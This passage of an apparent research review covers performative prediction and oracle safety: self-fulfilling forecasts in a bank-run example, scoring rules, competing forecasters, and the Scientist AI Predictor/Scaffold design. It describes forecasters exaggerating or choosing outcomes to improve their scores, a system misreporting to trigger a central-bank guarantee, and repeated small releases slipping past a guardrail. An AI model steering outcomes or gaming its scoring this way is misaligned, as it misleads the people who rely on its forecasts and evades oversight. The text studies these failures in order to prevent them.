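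Finding a stable model is much harder when the model has thousands of adjustable numbers. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly a model influences its own data. For a yes-or-no forecast under the quadratic rule, this measure is the steepest slope of f. If it is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the only stable model. The paper proves that once it is slightly above 1, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary game, even with a quadratic loss and linear reactions. Researchers think an efficient method for finding such equilibria is unlikely to exist.

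Questions that give a predictor a choice normally have slopes above 1 too, so they lie in the same region as the hard cases.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by letting the predictor pick at random among several models. They consider *no-regret* learning methods, which in the long run do at least as well on average as the best single model would have done on the same outcomes. Common methods, including gradient descent with shrinking steps and retraining on all past data, have this property for many kinds of loss. Farina and Perdomo prove that if the learner picks at random among all the models it has used so far, this mixture becomes stable, meaning that no single model would do better on the data the mixture produces.

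The proof assumes nothing about how people react, so it holds even if their reactions change abruptly at a threshold. Suppose again that an event happens if the forecast is 0.5 or less and doesn't happen otherwise, so that no single forecast is accurate. A forecaster that retrains on only the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If it starts at 0 but averages all the outcomes so far, it forecasts 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching 0.5. Farina and Perdomo cite public schools in Wisconsin as a real case of such a jump. The schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and students just below it are more likely to graduate than those just above.

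The theorem explains why common training methods don't run out of control, but it gives little information about where they settle. For the bank, always printing 0.1 and always printing 0.9 are both stable. Even a newspaper that tosses a coin to choose between printing 0 and 1 passes the test. Its average squared error is about 0.07, while any single number would have had at least 0.25 on the same banks. Neither forecast is accurate, but the test compares the mixture only with forecasters who print the same number every time.

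Treutlein and Hudson use a stricter test, in which the rival forecaster knows what the newspaper is about to print. When the newspaper prints 0, the rival predicts 0.081 and does better. Treutlein and Hudson prove that, under mild conditions, a predictor passes this test exactly when its average error shrinks to zero. Such a predictor may still keep switching between fixed points.

In a companion paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo reduce the number of models a company has to release before it finds a stable mixture. They also show that if influence is weak (a measure of at most 1), averaging the models in a suitable mixture gives one stable model. The bank example shows why influence has to be weak. Averaging 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.5, which is inaccurate because predicting it leads to a run 47.6% of the time.

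### Whether an unguided choice is safer

Oesterheld and colleagues think a predictor that ignores its own effect would probably be safer than a score-maximiser, because people can rely on its honest reports and because it doesn't pursue any goal when choosing among accurate answers. Its choice depends on where it starts and on details of the procedure. Treutlein and Hudson say such an oracle is safer if there is only one fixed point and it is safe, or if a randomly chosen fixed point is likely to be safe. They would still rather have an oracle predict only what it can't influence.

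A predictor's lack of a goal doesn't reduce its power to steer a single bank, but it matters more over many questions. Suppose a hundred banks have the same reaction function. A score-maximiser forecasts 1 for every bank, and about 95 have runs. If each forecast instead starts at a random point between 0 and 1, about 60 forecasts end at 0.1 and 40 at 0.9, and about 42 banks have runs. Because the starting points are independent, nothing pushes all the banks the same way.

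But engineers would normally start every forecast from the same value. If that value is 0.5, about 10 banks have runs, and if it is 0.7, about 90 do. A shared starting value pushes every bank in the same direction, as a goal would, and whoever sets it determines how many banks have runs, knowingly or not.

Whether random fixed points are likely to be safe depends on the question. If the question is about a single bank, the worst case is that one bank fails. A stop-gradient gives no protection when the only fixed point is harmful. In Armstrong's donor example, the only accurate prediction is £0, so a stop-gradient would lead to it, as would any other honest method.

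### The Predict-O-Matic

Another version of this dispute concerns the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary prediction machine from a story by the AI researcher Abram Demski. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argues that machine-learning systems are by default "dualists" about themselves. A system given data about its own behaviour looks for patterns as it would in any other data, and nothing marks the data as being about itself. Maxwell thought such a machine would have no special tendency to make self-fulfilling prophecies, and offered $100 to the first person who could explain clearly how it might go wrong.

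A predictor trained this way could still choose among self-fulfilling predictions without any self-awareness. Suppose it has learned that forecasts from a certain metal box on the editor's desk nearly always come true, but has not learned that it is the box. To predict whether the bank will have a run, it must guess what the box will tell depositors. A guess that made the box wrong would contradict the box's record, so the only guesses that fit are the self-fulfilling probabilities, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The predictor settles on one of these and prints it, and the printed forecast then comes true.

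A machine that tries to simulate itself can arrive at the same place. The simulated machine has to simulate another, and so on, until the computer runs short of resources and the innermost copy gives no answer. The copy above it then predicts what happens when there is no forecast, say 0.3. The next copy up predicts the reaction to 0.3, which is 0.246, and four more layers give 0.195, 0.155, 0.127 and 0.112. Each layer is one round of re-forecasting, so the machine moves towards 0.1 without publishing any of the intermediate steps.

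A reader called Bunthut came up with an example, adapted here to the bank, in which the machine acquires something like a goal. The machine assumes that the box always prints the most alarming forecast that will come true. It works out that this is 0.9, expects depositors to read 0.9, and concludes that the chance of a run is 0.9. It prints that number, which makes the assumption correct. Assuming that the box always prints the most reassuring accurate forecast would have confirmed itself just as well. So a rule for choosing among self-fulfilling predictions can itself be self-fulfilling, and a machine that aims only for accuracy has no reason to drop it.

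In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy described a machine that announces an outcome instead of a probability. It learns how often A and B happen, treats those rates as fixed, and announces each outcome as often as it expects it to happen. When it announces B, B always follows. When it announces A, A follows 99% of the time and B follows the other 1%, which raises the machine's estimate of how often B happens. Kosoy shows that the machine ends up announcing only B. The process favours the prediction that fulfils itself more reliably, even though the machine ignores its own influence.

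This matters for Oesterheld and colleagues' argument because language models typically produce text by sampling in much this way. If the machine announces A at rate q, the reaction function gives a resulting rate of 0.99q, so the only fixed point is q = 0. The theorem about resting points holds, but a reader who sees only single announcements would say that the machine had two nearly equally reliable predictions and moved towards one of them.

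In a more everyday example from Demski, a person often does whatever the machine predicts, provided they can see how to. The person keeps asking the machine what they will do next. The predictions make the person's habits a little more regular, the machine learns these more regular habits, and the predictions that work best as suggestions become established. Demski argues that the pair effectively carries out an optimisation, even though neither the person nor the machine is looking for a fixed point.

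These are thought experiments, and several depend on specific ways of computing a forecast, so they don't show that real systems behave like this. But they make it hard to argue that a predictor is safe merely because it has no concept of itself.

### When engineers keep the best performers

The people who choose between models may take a model's influence into account even if the model itself ignores it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with simple learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it weren't there, and they looked for changes in training that would reveal it.

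In Krueger and colleagues' first test, a learner predicts two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes exactly zero in the next round and so is easy to predict. With ordinary gradient training, learners almost never did this. The researchers then kept the same loss function but added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often made less accurate predictions in the current round to make later rounds easier.

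The second test was a game in which a learner's reward depends on its present move and its previous one. Defecting always earns more in the current round, but constant defection earns −0.5 per round and constant cooperation earns 0. A learner rewarded only for the present round should defect. Learners trained in the ordinary way defected, but selection from large populations often produced cooperators. Q-learning, a different learning method, failed the test in three of five runs even without such selection, cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The learner's past and present moves usually matched, so cooperation appeared to go with good rewards.

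To see how selection could affect the newspaper, suppose the bank's upper fixed point is at 0.92. Forecasters trained with a stop-gradient end at 0.1 or 0.92 depending on where they start, and the training doesn't favor either value. But those at 0.92 score about 0.03 higher on average, so a company that keeps the forecasters with the best records will gradually keep the ones that make runs likely. The difference is small compared with the random variation in individual scores, and it would take roughly 1,600 forecasts from each forecaster to show up clearly. That is a lot for a newspaper but very little for an automated system that compares thousands of models.

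Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. Context swapping brought behaviour close to that of ordinary training in both tests, although the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and selection was frequent.

Context swapping did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender, where showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Recommenders selected by population-based training became accurate sooner, but they also changed users' interests and the mix of users more. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. If that pattern holds elsewhere, weak models may pass a test for this problem that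 stronger ones would fail.

### What historical data leave open

*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, also by Hudson and Treutlein, explains why training a forecaster on old records and then freezing it doesn't guarantee that it will avoid these feedback loops. Nothing in the old records depended on the model's answers, so models that would account for their own influence in quite different ways can fit those records equally well. The difference appears only once people start reading the forecasts.

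Suppose the newspaper trains its system on thousands of banks from before it printed forecasts, and that 30% of the banks like the present one had runs. Three models fit these records perfectly, so they get the same training score. The first predicts what would happen to the present bank if nobody read its answer, and prints 0.3. The second predicts what will actually happen, including the effect of whatever the newspaper prints, and settles on 0.1 or 0.9. The third also predicts what will actually happen, but it picks the answer it expects to score best, and prints 1. The chance of a run under these models ranges from 10% to about 95%.

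Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle *consequence-blind* if it ignores every connection between its answer and the world it predicts, and they think this is the safest kind. One version they describe avoids fixed points by predicting what would happen if a simpler predictor's answer were published instead of its own. This oracle has only one possible answer and doesn't repeatedly re-forecast. If the simpler predictor always gives 0.5, the oracle answers 0.476, and the true chance becomes 0.446 once the newspaper prints that answer. But if the simpler predictor always gives 0, the true chance becomes about 0.09, and if it always gives 1, about 0.93. Whoever chooses the simpler predictor therefore has nearly as much power as whoever chooses between the fixed points.

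They also want the oracle to be myopic, meaning that it considers each answer in isolation. A system that cared about its later scores could print 0.7 today to get close to 0.9 after about a dozen rounds, much like the learners that gave up accuracy in Krueger and colleagues' first test. Hudson and Treutlein think myopia may plausibly be the default result of many training procedures but know of no way to make it more likely. They are less hopeful about full consequence-blindness, which they think unlikely to arise by default. (The Scientist AI programme has since proposed a way of training for it.)

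Researchers disagree about which kind of model training would produce. In the discussion of Maxwell's post, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who later mentored Hudson and Treutlein, argued that training favours simple models. A model that represents both its own way of making predictions and a predictor in the world that works the same way could save space by using the same machinery for both, and would then in effect recognise itself. Maxwell replied that the training data normally contain nothing about the model's own workings, so there is no duplicate to remove. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that much depends on whether training stops. A model trained on a fixed set of records may stay a dualist, but if engineers keep training it on the results of its own published forecasts, training will favour a version that anticipates its effect, because that version will be more accurate.

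Experiments on language models could help settle this, but there appears to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of whether trained forecasters favour answers that become easier to get right once announced. The nearest work, *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), trains a model on questions from the betting market Polymarket that have already been resolved. The model sees only information from before a cutoff date and writes several lines of reasoning, each ending in a probability. The researchers rank pairs of these by how close each probability came to the actual result and train the model on the rankings. Its forecasts improved more than those of a control model trained on random rankings.

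None of those forecasts could have affected the result, so the improvement doesn't show which of the newspaper's three models this training would produce. The ranking method would remain fairly safe on live questions, since it compares both forecasts with the same outcome and gives neither any credit for having caused it. If engineers instead published each forecast and rewarded the model according to what followed, they would be training a score-maximiser. Researchers could test this directly with simulated depositors, knowing exactly how they respond to forecasts. They could train some copies of a language model on old records and others on the results of their own published forecasts, then ask all of them about a bank for which a forecast of either 0.1 or 0.92 would prove accurate if published. If the copies trained on their own results chose 0.92 more often than their starting points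 would explain, the training would have taught them to prefer the more predictable outcome.

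## New scoring rules and competing forecasters

A stop-gradient keeps a forecaster from improving its score by exaggerating or by favouring the more predictable outcome. Other researchers change the scoring rule instead and let the forecaster anticipate its own effect. Some of their rules remove only the incentive to exaggerate, while others also remove the preference for predictable outcomes. But a forecaster with no preference between self-fulfilling predictions of 0.1 and 0.9 must still report one of them.

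### Making exaggeration expensive

On yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows a limit on the slope of the reaction function can make the exaggeration as small as they like. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this with an exponential scoring rule. Apart from a constant factor, a forecast of p earns

- e^(Kp) × (1/K + 1 − p) if the event happens,
- e^(Kp) × (1/K − p) if it does not,

where the designer sets K. When the forecast can't affect the event, the truth earns most. When it can, the best forecast exceeds the true probability by the slope of f divided by K, so a larger K means a smaller error.

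The bank's steepest slope is 1.245, so K = 125 keeps the error below one percentage point. The forecaster then predicts a 0.913 chance of a run, and the true chance is 0.908. It chooses the upper forecast because an accurate forecast scores e^(Kp)/K on average, which rises with p. If the designer instead applies the same rule to the probability that the bank survives, the forecaster predicts a 0.095 chance of a run, and the true chance is 0.098. Little exaggeration remains in either case, but the designer's choice of which outcome to call "the event" changes the chance of a run by 81 percentage points.

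The rule also makes accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. With K = 125, a small error at 0.9 is penalized about 10^43 times as heavily as the same error at 0.1. If the newspaper accepts errors of up to 10 points, K can fall to 12.5, but the ratio is still about 22,000. Oesterheld and colleagues call it unrealistic to pay a human expert millions of dollars for forecasts near two thirds and a few cents for forecasts near one half. An AI system trained this way might forecast badly wherever the penalties are small. The researchers prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this imbalance, and that it grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

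The guarantee fails when a question has three or more outcomes. Suppose the bank may suffer a run, merge with a larger bank or carry on as before. A forecast is then a point in a triangle, and contour lines on the triangle join the accurate forecasts that earn the same score. The forecaster can misreport along a contour as well as across it. A misreport along a contour lowers the score substantially only where the contour bends sharply. A closed curve can't bend sharply all the way round, so every rule has a nearly straight stretch where such a misreport lowers the score very little. If readers respond to the misreport in a way that makes the outcome more predictable, the forecaster scores higher by misreporting.

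Oesterheld and colleagues show how to construct such readers for any proper rule. Their proof rules out perfect accuracy, but the minimum error it establishes is small, roughly a tenth of a percentage point if a ten-point change in the forecast moves the true probabilities by at most one point. Nobody has shown how much larger the error would be under the best possible rule.

### Fining a forecaster who strays

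Human forecasters can also be audited. For example, investigators can subpoena a financial institution's documents if it misreports a key figure. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds such audits to the forecaster's incentives. An event has a baseline probability b, and the forecaster announces x. In one version of the model, the true probability moves towards the forecast, to αx + (1 − α)b, where α measures the forecaster's influence. In the other, an extreme forecast pushes the true probability towards one half, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain. The further the forecast is from b, the more likely an audit is to expose it, in which case the forecaster is fined.

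Chan counts a forecast as honest if it equals b, and proves that under a strictly proper rule no fine, however large, makes an honest forecast the best choice, except when b is 0, 0.5 or 1. As with the scores for the bank forecast, the forecaster always gains more from influencing the event with some small misreport than they lose by it. Suppose b = 0.7, α = 0.5, the forecaster earns minus the squared error, and the chance of being caught misreporting is the squared distance from b. With a fine of 1, the best forecast is 0.8. A fine of 10 lowers it to 0.71, and a fine of 100 to 0.701.

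Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed amount whatever happens and keeping the audits. The forecaster then has nothing to gain from influencing the event, and it minimises its expected fine by reporting b. Chan points out that the audit requires somebody to know roughly what b is, although an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as the true one. Chan also finds it unclear how to fine an algorithm.

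In the bank example, an auditor who believes that the baseline is 0.3 makes the forecaster publish 0.3, as a counterfactual oracle would, and the true chance of a run becomes 0.246. An auditor who compares forecasts with the runs that follow them can't object to either 0.1 or 0.9. Whoever sets the audit standard therefore now chooses the forecast.

### Leaving predictability out of the score

Boeken and colleagues propose dropping the part of the quadratic score that rewards predictable events and scoring only the inaccuracy. Nobody can observe the true probability of a single run, so the newspaper has to estimate it from several similar banks that received the same forecast. If a share r of n banks suffer runs after a forecast of p, the penalty is

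(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

On average, the second term cancels the part of the penalty that comes from chance. It needs at least two banks, but the incentive is right even when the estimate is rough.

The forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 now all have an average penalty of zero. A forecast of 1, which scored best under the quadratic rule, has an average penalty of about 0.003. The forecaster therefore prints an accurate forecast but has no reason to prefer one over another. Any other influence on its choice, however slight, could then determine whether the chance of a run is 10% or 90%.

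This also assumes that the banks' outcomes are independent once the forecasts are published. If a run at one bank spreads to others, the second term is too small to cancel the effect of chance. The remaining penalty is larger for less predictable outcomes, so the preference for predictable outcomes returns.

### Rewarding forecasters for beating each other

Competition can remove the reward for predictability without estimating anything. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, pays each forecaster its own score minus the average score of its rivals on the same event. With two forecasters, the first receives

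S(p₁, outcome) − S(p₂, outcome).

If the event becomes easier to predict, both scores rise equally and the difference stays the same. Under the quadratic rule, the first forecaster's average reward is 2(p₂ − q)² − 2(p₁ − q)², where q is the true probability, so only the forecasters' relative accuracy matters. The rewards always add up to zero, so Hudson calls the competition zero-sum.

Hudson designed the scheme for a decision-maker who asks what would happen under each of several options, picks one, and scores only the forecasts for that option. In one of Hudson's examples, 90% of one type of intensive-care patient die without extra care, and 20% die with it. A lone forecaster whose score is minus the squared error can raise it by claiming that 95% would die even with the care, much as with the false traffic forecast for Route A. The hospital then withholds the care, which makes the deaths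 easier to predict.

Suppose the hospital asks two forecasters and judges each option by the more favourable forecast. If both tell the lie, they tie. If one then switches to the truth, the hospital gives the care, and the truthful forecaster beats its rival by 0.56 on average. If both tell the truth and one switches to the lie, the hospital relies on the other's forecast, so its decision stays the same and the liar loses by 0.56.

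Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this competition, the decision-maker takes the option they would choose if they knew the truth, and that the forecasts for that option are honest. Among rules that treat all outcomes, options and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve both results, so Hudson thinks such incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If one forecaster knows more than its rival, it earns most on the option that the rival misjudges most, so it has a reason to steer the decision toward that option. Hudson leaves the case of forecasters with different information to future work.

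Collusion is less of a threat than it might seem. The forecasters' scores always sum to zero, so if all of them conspired, they would gain nothing to share and would need some motive other than the score. Partial cooperation can even help. If the hospital averages the forecasts instead of using the most favourable one, the guarantee holds for two forecasters, but with three or more, a single honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the others' pessimism. Hudson's 2024 version of *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that the guarantee returns if any group of forecasters can coordinate, because the others can then act together against a liar.

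Hudson tested the scheme in a small simulation with eight options and eight outcomes, in which a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. The simulated decision-maker usually chose options that the forecasts made attractive, and the training let the forecaster exploit this. Without competition, the forecaster became very accurate about the options it led the decision-maker to choose. Its accuracy across all the options rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With competition, accuracy across all the options and the decision-maker's results both kept improving.

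In one version of the competition, the model played against a frozen copy of itself. The copy's score always equals the model's own, so any gain from steering the decision cancels exactly, leaving only the incentive to be accurate. This is another way to implement a stop-gradient, and the two methods gave nearly the same results in a second test on a forecaster that had already learned to manipulate.

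Another version made the model compete against a slightly different forecast, which Hudson produced by randomly switching off parts of the same network. This undid the manipulation faster and more completely. Hudson suspects that the more accurate of the two forecasts gained by having its option chosen, which helped the training escape bad habits. The same incentive could lead a better-informed forecaster to steer events. Hudson has not yet tried the method on real-world data.

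### Whether rivals would abandon 0.9

The bank-run question offers no list of options, so the newspaper needs a rule for turning several forecasts into one printed number. Suppose it asks three forecasters, pays them by Hudson's formula and prints the middle forecast. If all three report 0.1, the true chance is 0.1 and they tie. A forecaster that switches to another number doesn't change what the newspaper prints, so it becomes less accurate than the others and loses. The same is true if all three report 0.9. Each forecaster's best report is therefore whatever it expects the others to say, much as a depositor's best choice depends on what the other depositors will do.

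Oesterheld and colleagues model a large prediction market in which each trader has little weight. They show that its forecast ends up close to a fixed point, but this result doesn't determine which one either.

With two forecasters and a newspaper that prints their average, 0.9 is no longer an equilibrium. If one forecaster reports 0 while its rival stays at 0.9, the newspaper prints 0.45 and the true chance of a run is 0.415. Both forecasts are far off, but 0 is closer and wins by 0.13. If both report 0.1 and one switches to 1, the newspaper prints 0.55 and the true chance is 0.538, which is slightly closer to 0.1 than to 1, so the switch loses. Only 0.1 therefore remains an equilibrium, because the repelling fixed point at 0.6 is nearer to 0.9 than to 0.1. If that point were at 0.4, only 0.9 would remain. With three or more forecasters, both are equilibria again, because one forecaster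 can't move the average far enough.

The editor can also steer the outcome openly through the choice of printing rule. If the newspaper always prints the lower of two forecasts and both forecasters report 0.9, either can switch to 0.1. The newspaper then prints 0.1, which proves correct, and the forecaster that switched wins by 1.28. If the newspaper always prints the higher forecast, the same reasoning leads from 0.1 to 0.9. Zero-sum competition removes the forecasters' own interest in the outcome, and the printing rule then determines whether a bank run is likely.

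### Forecasting the result of each decision

The separate forecasts of Covid-19 cases with and without social distancing together made a conditional forecast, which gives a probability for each of several circumstances. Boeken and colleagues call the event *forecast-invariant* if, once those circumstances are known, the forecast doesn't affect its probability any further. The circumstances then screen off the forecast's influence, and exactly one conditional forecast is correct. Boeken and colleagues also show that if we know only which things influence which, we can be sure a correct forecast exists only if the circumstances screen off its influence.

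In the bank example, the AI system could report its forecast privately, instead of in the newspaper, to a central bank that is considering a public guarantee of all deposits. It might forecast a 30% chance of a run without the guarantee and 2% with it. Depositors would see the guarantee but not the forecast, so the forecast could affect them only through the central bank's decision. If somebody leaked the forecast, depositors would react to it directly and the screening would fail.

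This private forecast has only one correct answer, so the system can't choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. But, as in the hospital, nobody can check the forecast for the decision that isn't taken, and this gives the system a choice again. Suppose the central bank will issue the guarantee if the forecast risk without it is above 40%. If the system truthfully reports 30%, the central bank doesn't issue the guarantee, and the system averages 0.58 under the quadratic rule. If it reports 50%, the central bank issues the guarantee, and the system averages 0.96 for its correct forecast of a 2% risk with the guarantee. The public has then taken on a liability that the central bank wouldn't have chosen given a truthful forecast, and the system's record shows no error because the 50% forecast is never checked.

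A rival forecaster under Hudson's scheme would correct this. If the rival reports 30% and the central bank goes by the more favourable forecast for each decision, the bank issues no guarantee and the exaggerator loses by 0.08.

Boeken and colleagues propose a solution that needs only one forecaster. The central bank pays the forecaster according to how good the outcome is for the central bank, plus a small bonus for accuracy. Suppose the central bank values a calm year without a guarantee at 1, a run without a guarantee at 0, and any year with a guarantee at 0.6. Leaving the bank alone is then worth 0.7 on average, and the guarantee 0.6. If the accuracy bonus is at most 0.05, a lie that brings about the guarantee earns at most 0.65, which is less than the 0.7 or more that the forecaster earns by telling the truth.

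This works only if the central bank knows in advance that its options differ in value by more than the bonus. The bank must also write down what it values. Hudson's scheme was meant to avoid this because people find it hard to state all their values. If the bank leaves out the cost of the guarantee to taxpayers, the forecaster has a reason to bring the guarantee about even when taxpayers would be better off without it.

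Conditional forecasts can also influence anything that the listed options don't specify. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for forecasts about several restaurants without saying which dish they would order. A forecast that they won't enjoy a restaurant may lead them to choose a cheaper dish there. Similarly, a forecast for "a guarantee" could influence how large a guarantee the central bank gives. The central bank can reduce this influence by listing more detailed options, and Hudson shows how to search a long list quickly. The forecasters compare one half of the list with the other, the decision-maker keeps the better half, and they repeat this until one option is left. Ten comparisons are enough for about a thousand options.

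## Scientist AI, which moves the choice into an audited rule

When forecasters have no preference between 0.1 and 0.9, something else determines the choice, such as the newspaper's rule for combining their forecasts. The Scientist AI programme's designers accept that some rule has to make this choice. They want to take the choice away from the trained system, write the rule down and let others check it.

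The programme's formal safety case is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. It divides the system into a *Predictor* and a *Scaffold*. The Predictor is a neural network that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it might give rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 a probability of 0.05. The Scaffold is the surrounding code that controls what is released. The paper leaves the choice among self-fulfilling forecasts to the Scaffold.

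### A single target for the Predictor

The Predictor learns from a fixed collection of records. Before training, software labels each record as either a fact, such as a measurement or a proved theorem, or a claim that somebody made. Training then moves the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the records and a set of starting assumptions (the prior). Each question has only one posterior probability for a given prior and set of records.

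In the bank example, the prediction seems not to be unique, because the chance of a run depends on what the newspaper prints. Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a released forecast as an intervention, something done to the world from outside. The Predictor answers the kind of question that Fornasiere and colleagues proposed, such as how likely a run is if the system releases a forecast of 0.5. Because each question specifies the release, the Predictor never has to find a forecast that stays accurate once released. No learning signal passes back through the release, much as with a stop-gradient.

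When the Scaffold queries the Predictor about a supposed release of 0.9, the Predictor should treat the release as an intervention, not as evidence about the bank's loans, and count only the number's effect on depositors. Someone who sees 0.9 printed in the newspaper, by contrast, may suspect that the newspaper's system has detected bad loans. To help the Predictor learn how forecasts affect outcomes, engineers can add to its records toy cases in which a forecast influenced its own outcome.

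### How the Scaffold finds candidates

The Scaffold looks for a number q that the Predictor would still give after allowing for the release of q:

q = Q(run, if the system releases q),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate. This is the condition f(q) = q, with an estimated reaction function in place of the true one. It can have several solutions or none. For the bank it has three, if the Predictor's estimates are exact.

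A consistent error of a few points in the Predictor's estimates could decide the bank's future by leaving the Scaffold only one candidate. Between 0.6 and 0.9, the bank's true curve is never more than 2.2 points above the diagonal. If the Predictor underestimated the chance of a run by 3 points after every forecast, the only solution would be about 0.056. If it overestimated the chance by 6 points, the only solution would be a forecast that a run is certain.

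Bengio and colleagues require the Scaffold to follow explicit, audited criteria whenever it selects something, including when it chooses among self-fulfilling forecasts. They accept several kinds of criteria:

- the Predictor's training loss
- its calibration on the fixed records
- its results on a fixed set of tests
- how nearly a candidate satisfies the equation
- the Predictor's own estimates of harm

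The first three measure the Predictor, not the forecast, so they can't distinguish 0.1 from 0.9. All three candidates also satisfy the equation exactly. Only the harm estimates can separate them. For example, Bengio and colleagues suggest preferring the candidate with the lower predicted chance of a harmful event.

Rounding could break the tie by accident. In the paper, the system releases numbers with a fixed number of binary digits. With eight digits, no number satisfies the bank's equation exactly, and in such cases the Scaffold may release the number that comes closest, which is about 0.602. If it does, the estimated chance of a run differs from the forecast by 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.06 for the number nearest 0.9 and 0.09 for the number nearest 0.1. The gap is smallest near 0.6 because the slope of f is closest to 1 there. To keep rounding from selecting this unstable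 forecast, designers would have to count near misses as solutions and then compare their harm.

### Releasing nothing

The Scaffold can also withhold a prediction by releasing a "no prediction" symbol instead of a number. LawZero illustrates this with a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives a 55% chance of success. The system then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so it withholds the figure.

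A *guardrail* makes this decision. It compares the chance of harm if the system releases the forecast with the chance if it releases nothing, and blocks the forecast if the increase reaches a threshold. Bengio and colleagues measure the increase in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of harm. Suppose the harm is a bank run, its chance is 0.3 if the system releases nothing, and the threshold is 0.5. Releasing a forecast of 0.1 lowers the log-odds, while 0.6 raises them by 1.25 and 0.9 by 3.04, so the guardrail allows only the forecast of 0.1.

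The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is 0.05, even a forecast of 0.1 raises the log-odds by 0.75, so the guardrail blocks all three forecasts and the chance of a run stays at 5%. If it is 0.95, all three forecasts lower the chance of a run, and the guardrail would allow even 0.9, so a tie-break is still necessary.

Like the counterfactual oracle's blank space, a missing forecast may itself frighten depositors, especially if they know that the guardrail withholds only forecasts it classifies as too dangerous. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding a forecast is the cautious option, and say that situations where withholding one is risky need a separate analysis.

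A limit on each release doesn't limit the combined effect of many releases. Suppose the newspaper updates its forecast ten times, and each update raises the log-odds of a run by 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5. If the chance of a run starts at 30%, it ends at about 96%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a total risk budget as one remedy, but leave the details to future work.

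### The random walk

During training, a Predictor could still learn to favour certain outcomes. LawZero compares this with a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who has to predict the result of a match. The player can be sure of being right by predicting a defeat and then losing on purpose.

Bengio and colleagues therefore require *consequence-invariant* training. Informally, no part of the training may reward or select a Predictor for the effects its answers have once released. This also rules out choosing between saved versions of the Predictor by their accuracy after release. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, a similar kind of selection led learners to make their environment more predictable.

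The formal definition is a symmetry condition. If relabelling the possible futures leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, a consequence-invariant predictor gives the relabelled question the same answer as the original.

The paper's example is a random walk on the integers that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. Before each step, the system announces the chance of a step to the right. If the announced chance is between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the true chance. A lower announcement makes the true chance 1/4, and a higher one makes it 3/4. The reaction function runs along the diagonal from 1/4 to 3/4, so every announcement in that range is self-fulfilling.

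Suppose a predictor favoured position 10. It could announce 3/4 when the walker was to the left of 10, 1/4 when it was to the right, and 1/2 at 10. The walker would take about 20 steps on average to reach 10. After that it would spend a third of its time there and 93% of its time within two steps of it. Every announcement would be accurate. If the predictor always announced 1/2 instead, the walker would typically be about 100 steps from the start after 10,000 turns.

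A consequence-invariant predictor can't steer the walker to 10 this way. In the example, swapping left and right everywhere changes no prior probability, so the predictor must give a step right from position 3 the same probability as a step left from position −3. If it announces a 3/4 chance of a step right at 3, it must announce a 1/4 chance of a step right at −3. To bring the walker to 10, it would have to announce 3/4 at both.

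A predictor can meet this condition and still pull the walker back to 0. It can announce 1/4 at position 3 and 3/4 at −3, as the mirror symmetry requires, and the walker will stay near its starting point. The predictor could also push the walker towards 10 whenever the walker is to the right of 0, and towards −10 whenever it is to the left. Chance would decide the side, but the walker would almost always end up near 10 or −10.

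Bengio and colleagues point out that a target at the centre of the symmetry has no protection. They also say that the protection depends on how many symmetries there are, and that they don't analyse this "critical caveat". In another version, the positions form a ring and the starting point is random, so all positions are interchangeable and an invariant predictor can't favour any of them.

The protection also depends on the prior. The mirror argument assumes that the prior gives every announcement the same probability. If the prior instead gave probability 1 to the system making one particular self-fulfilling announcement, the honest posterior would do the same and still count as invariant. Bengio and colleagues conclude that any definition the honest posterior satisfies must depend on the prior. They require only the training to be invariant, since a trained network will have lopsided errors,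 and they say that even the training's invariance is hard to verify from the network's behaviour.

The bank example has no useful symmetry of this kind. Swapping "run" and "no run" would work only if a forecast of 0.5 produced a 50% chance of a run, but it produces 47.6%. Runs and calm also differ in many other ways in the records. Invariant training may prevent the Predictor from learning to favor one outcome, but it doesn't determine which of the three forecasts the newspaper should print.

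### Steering by the designers' idea of harm

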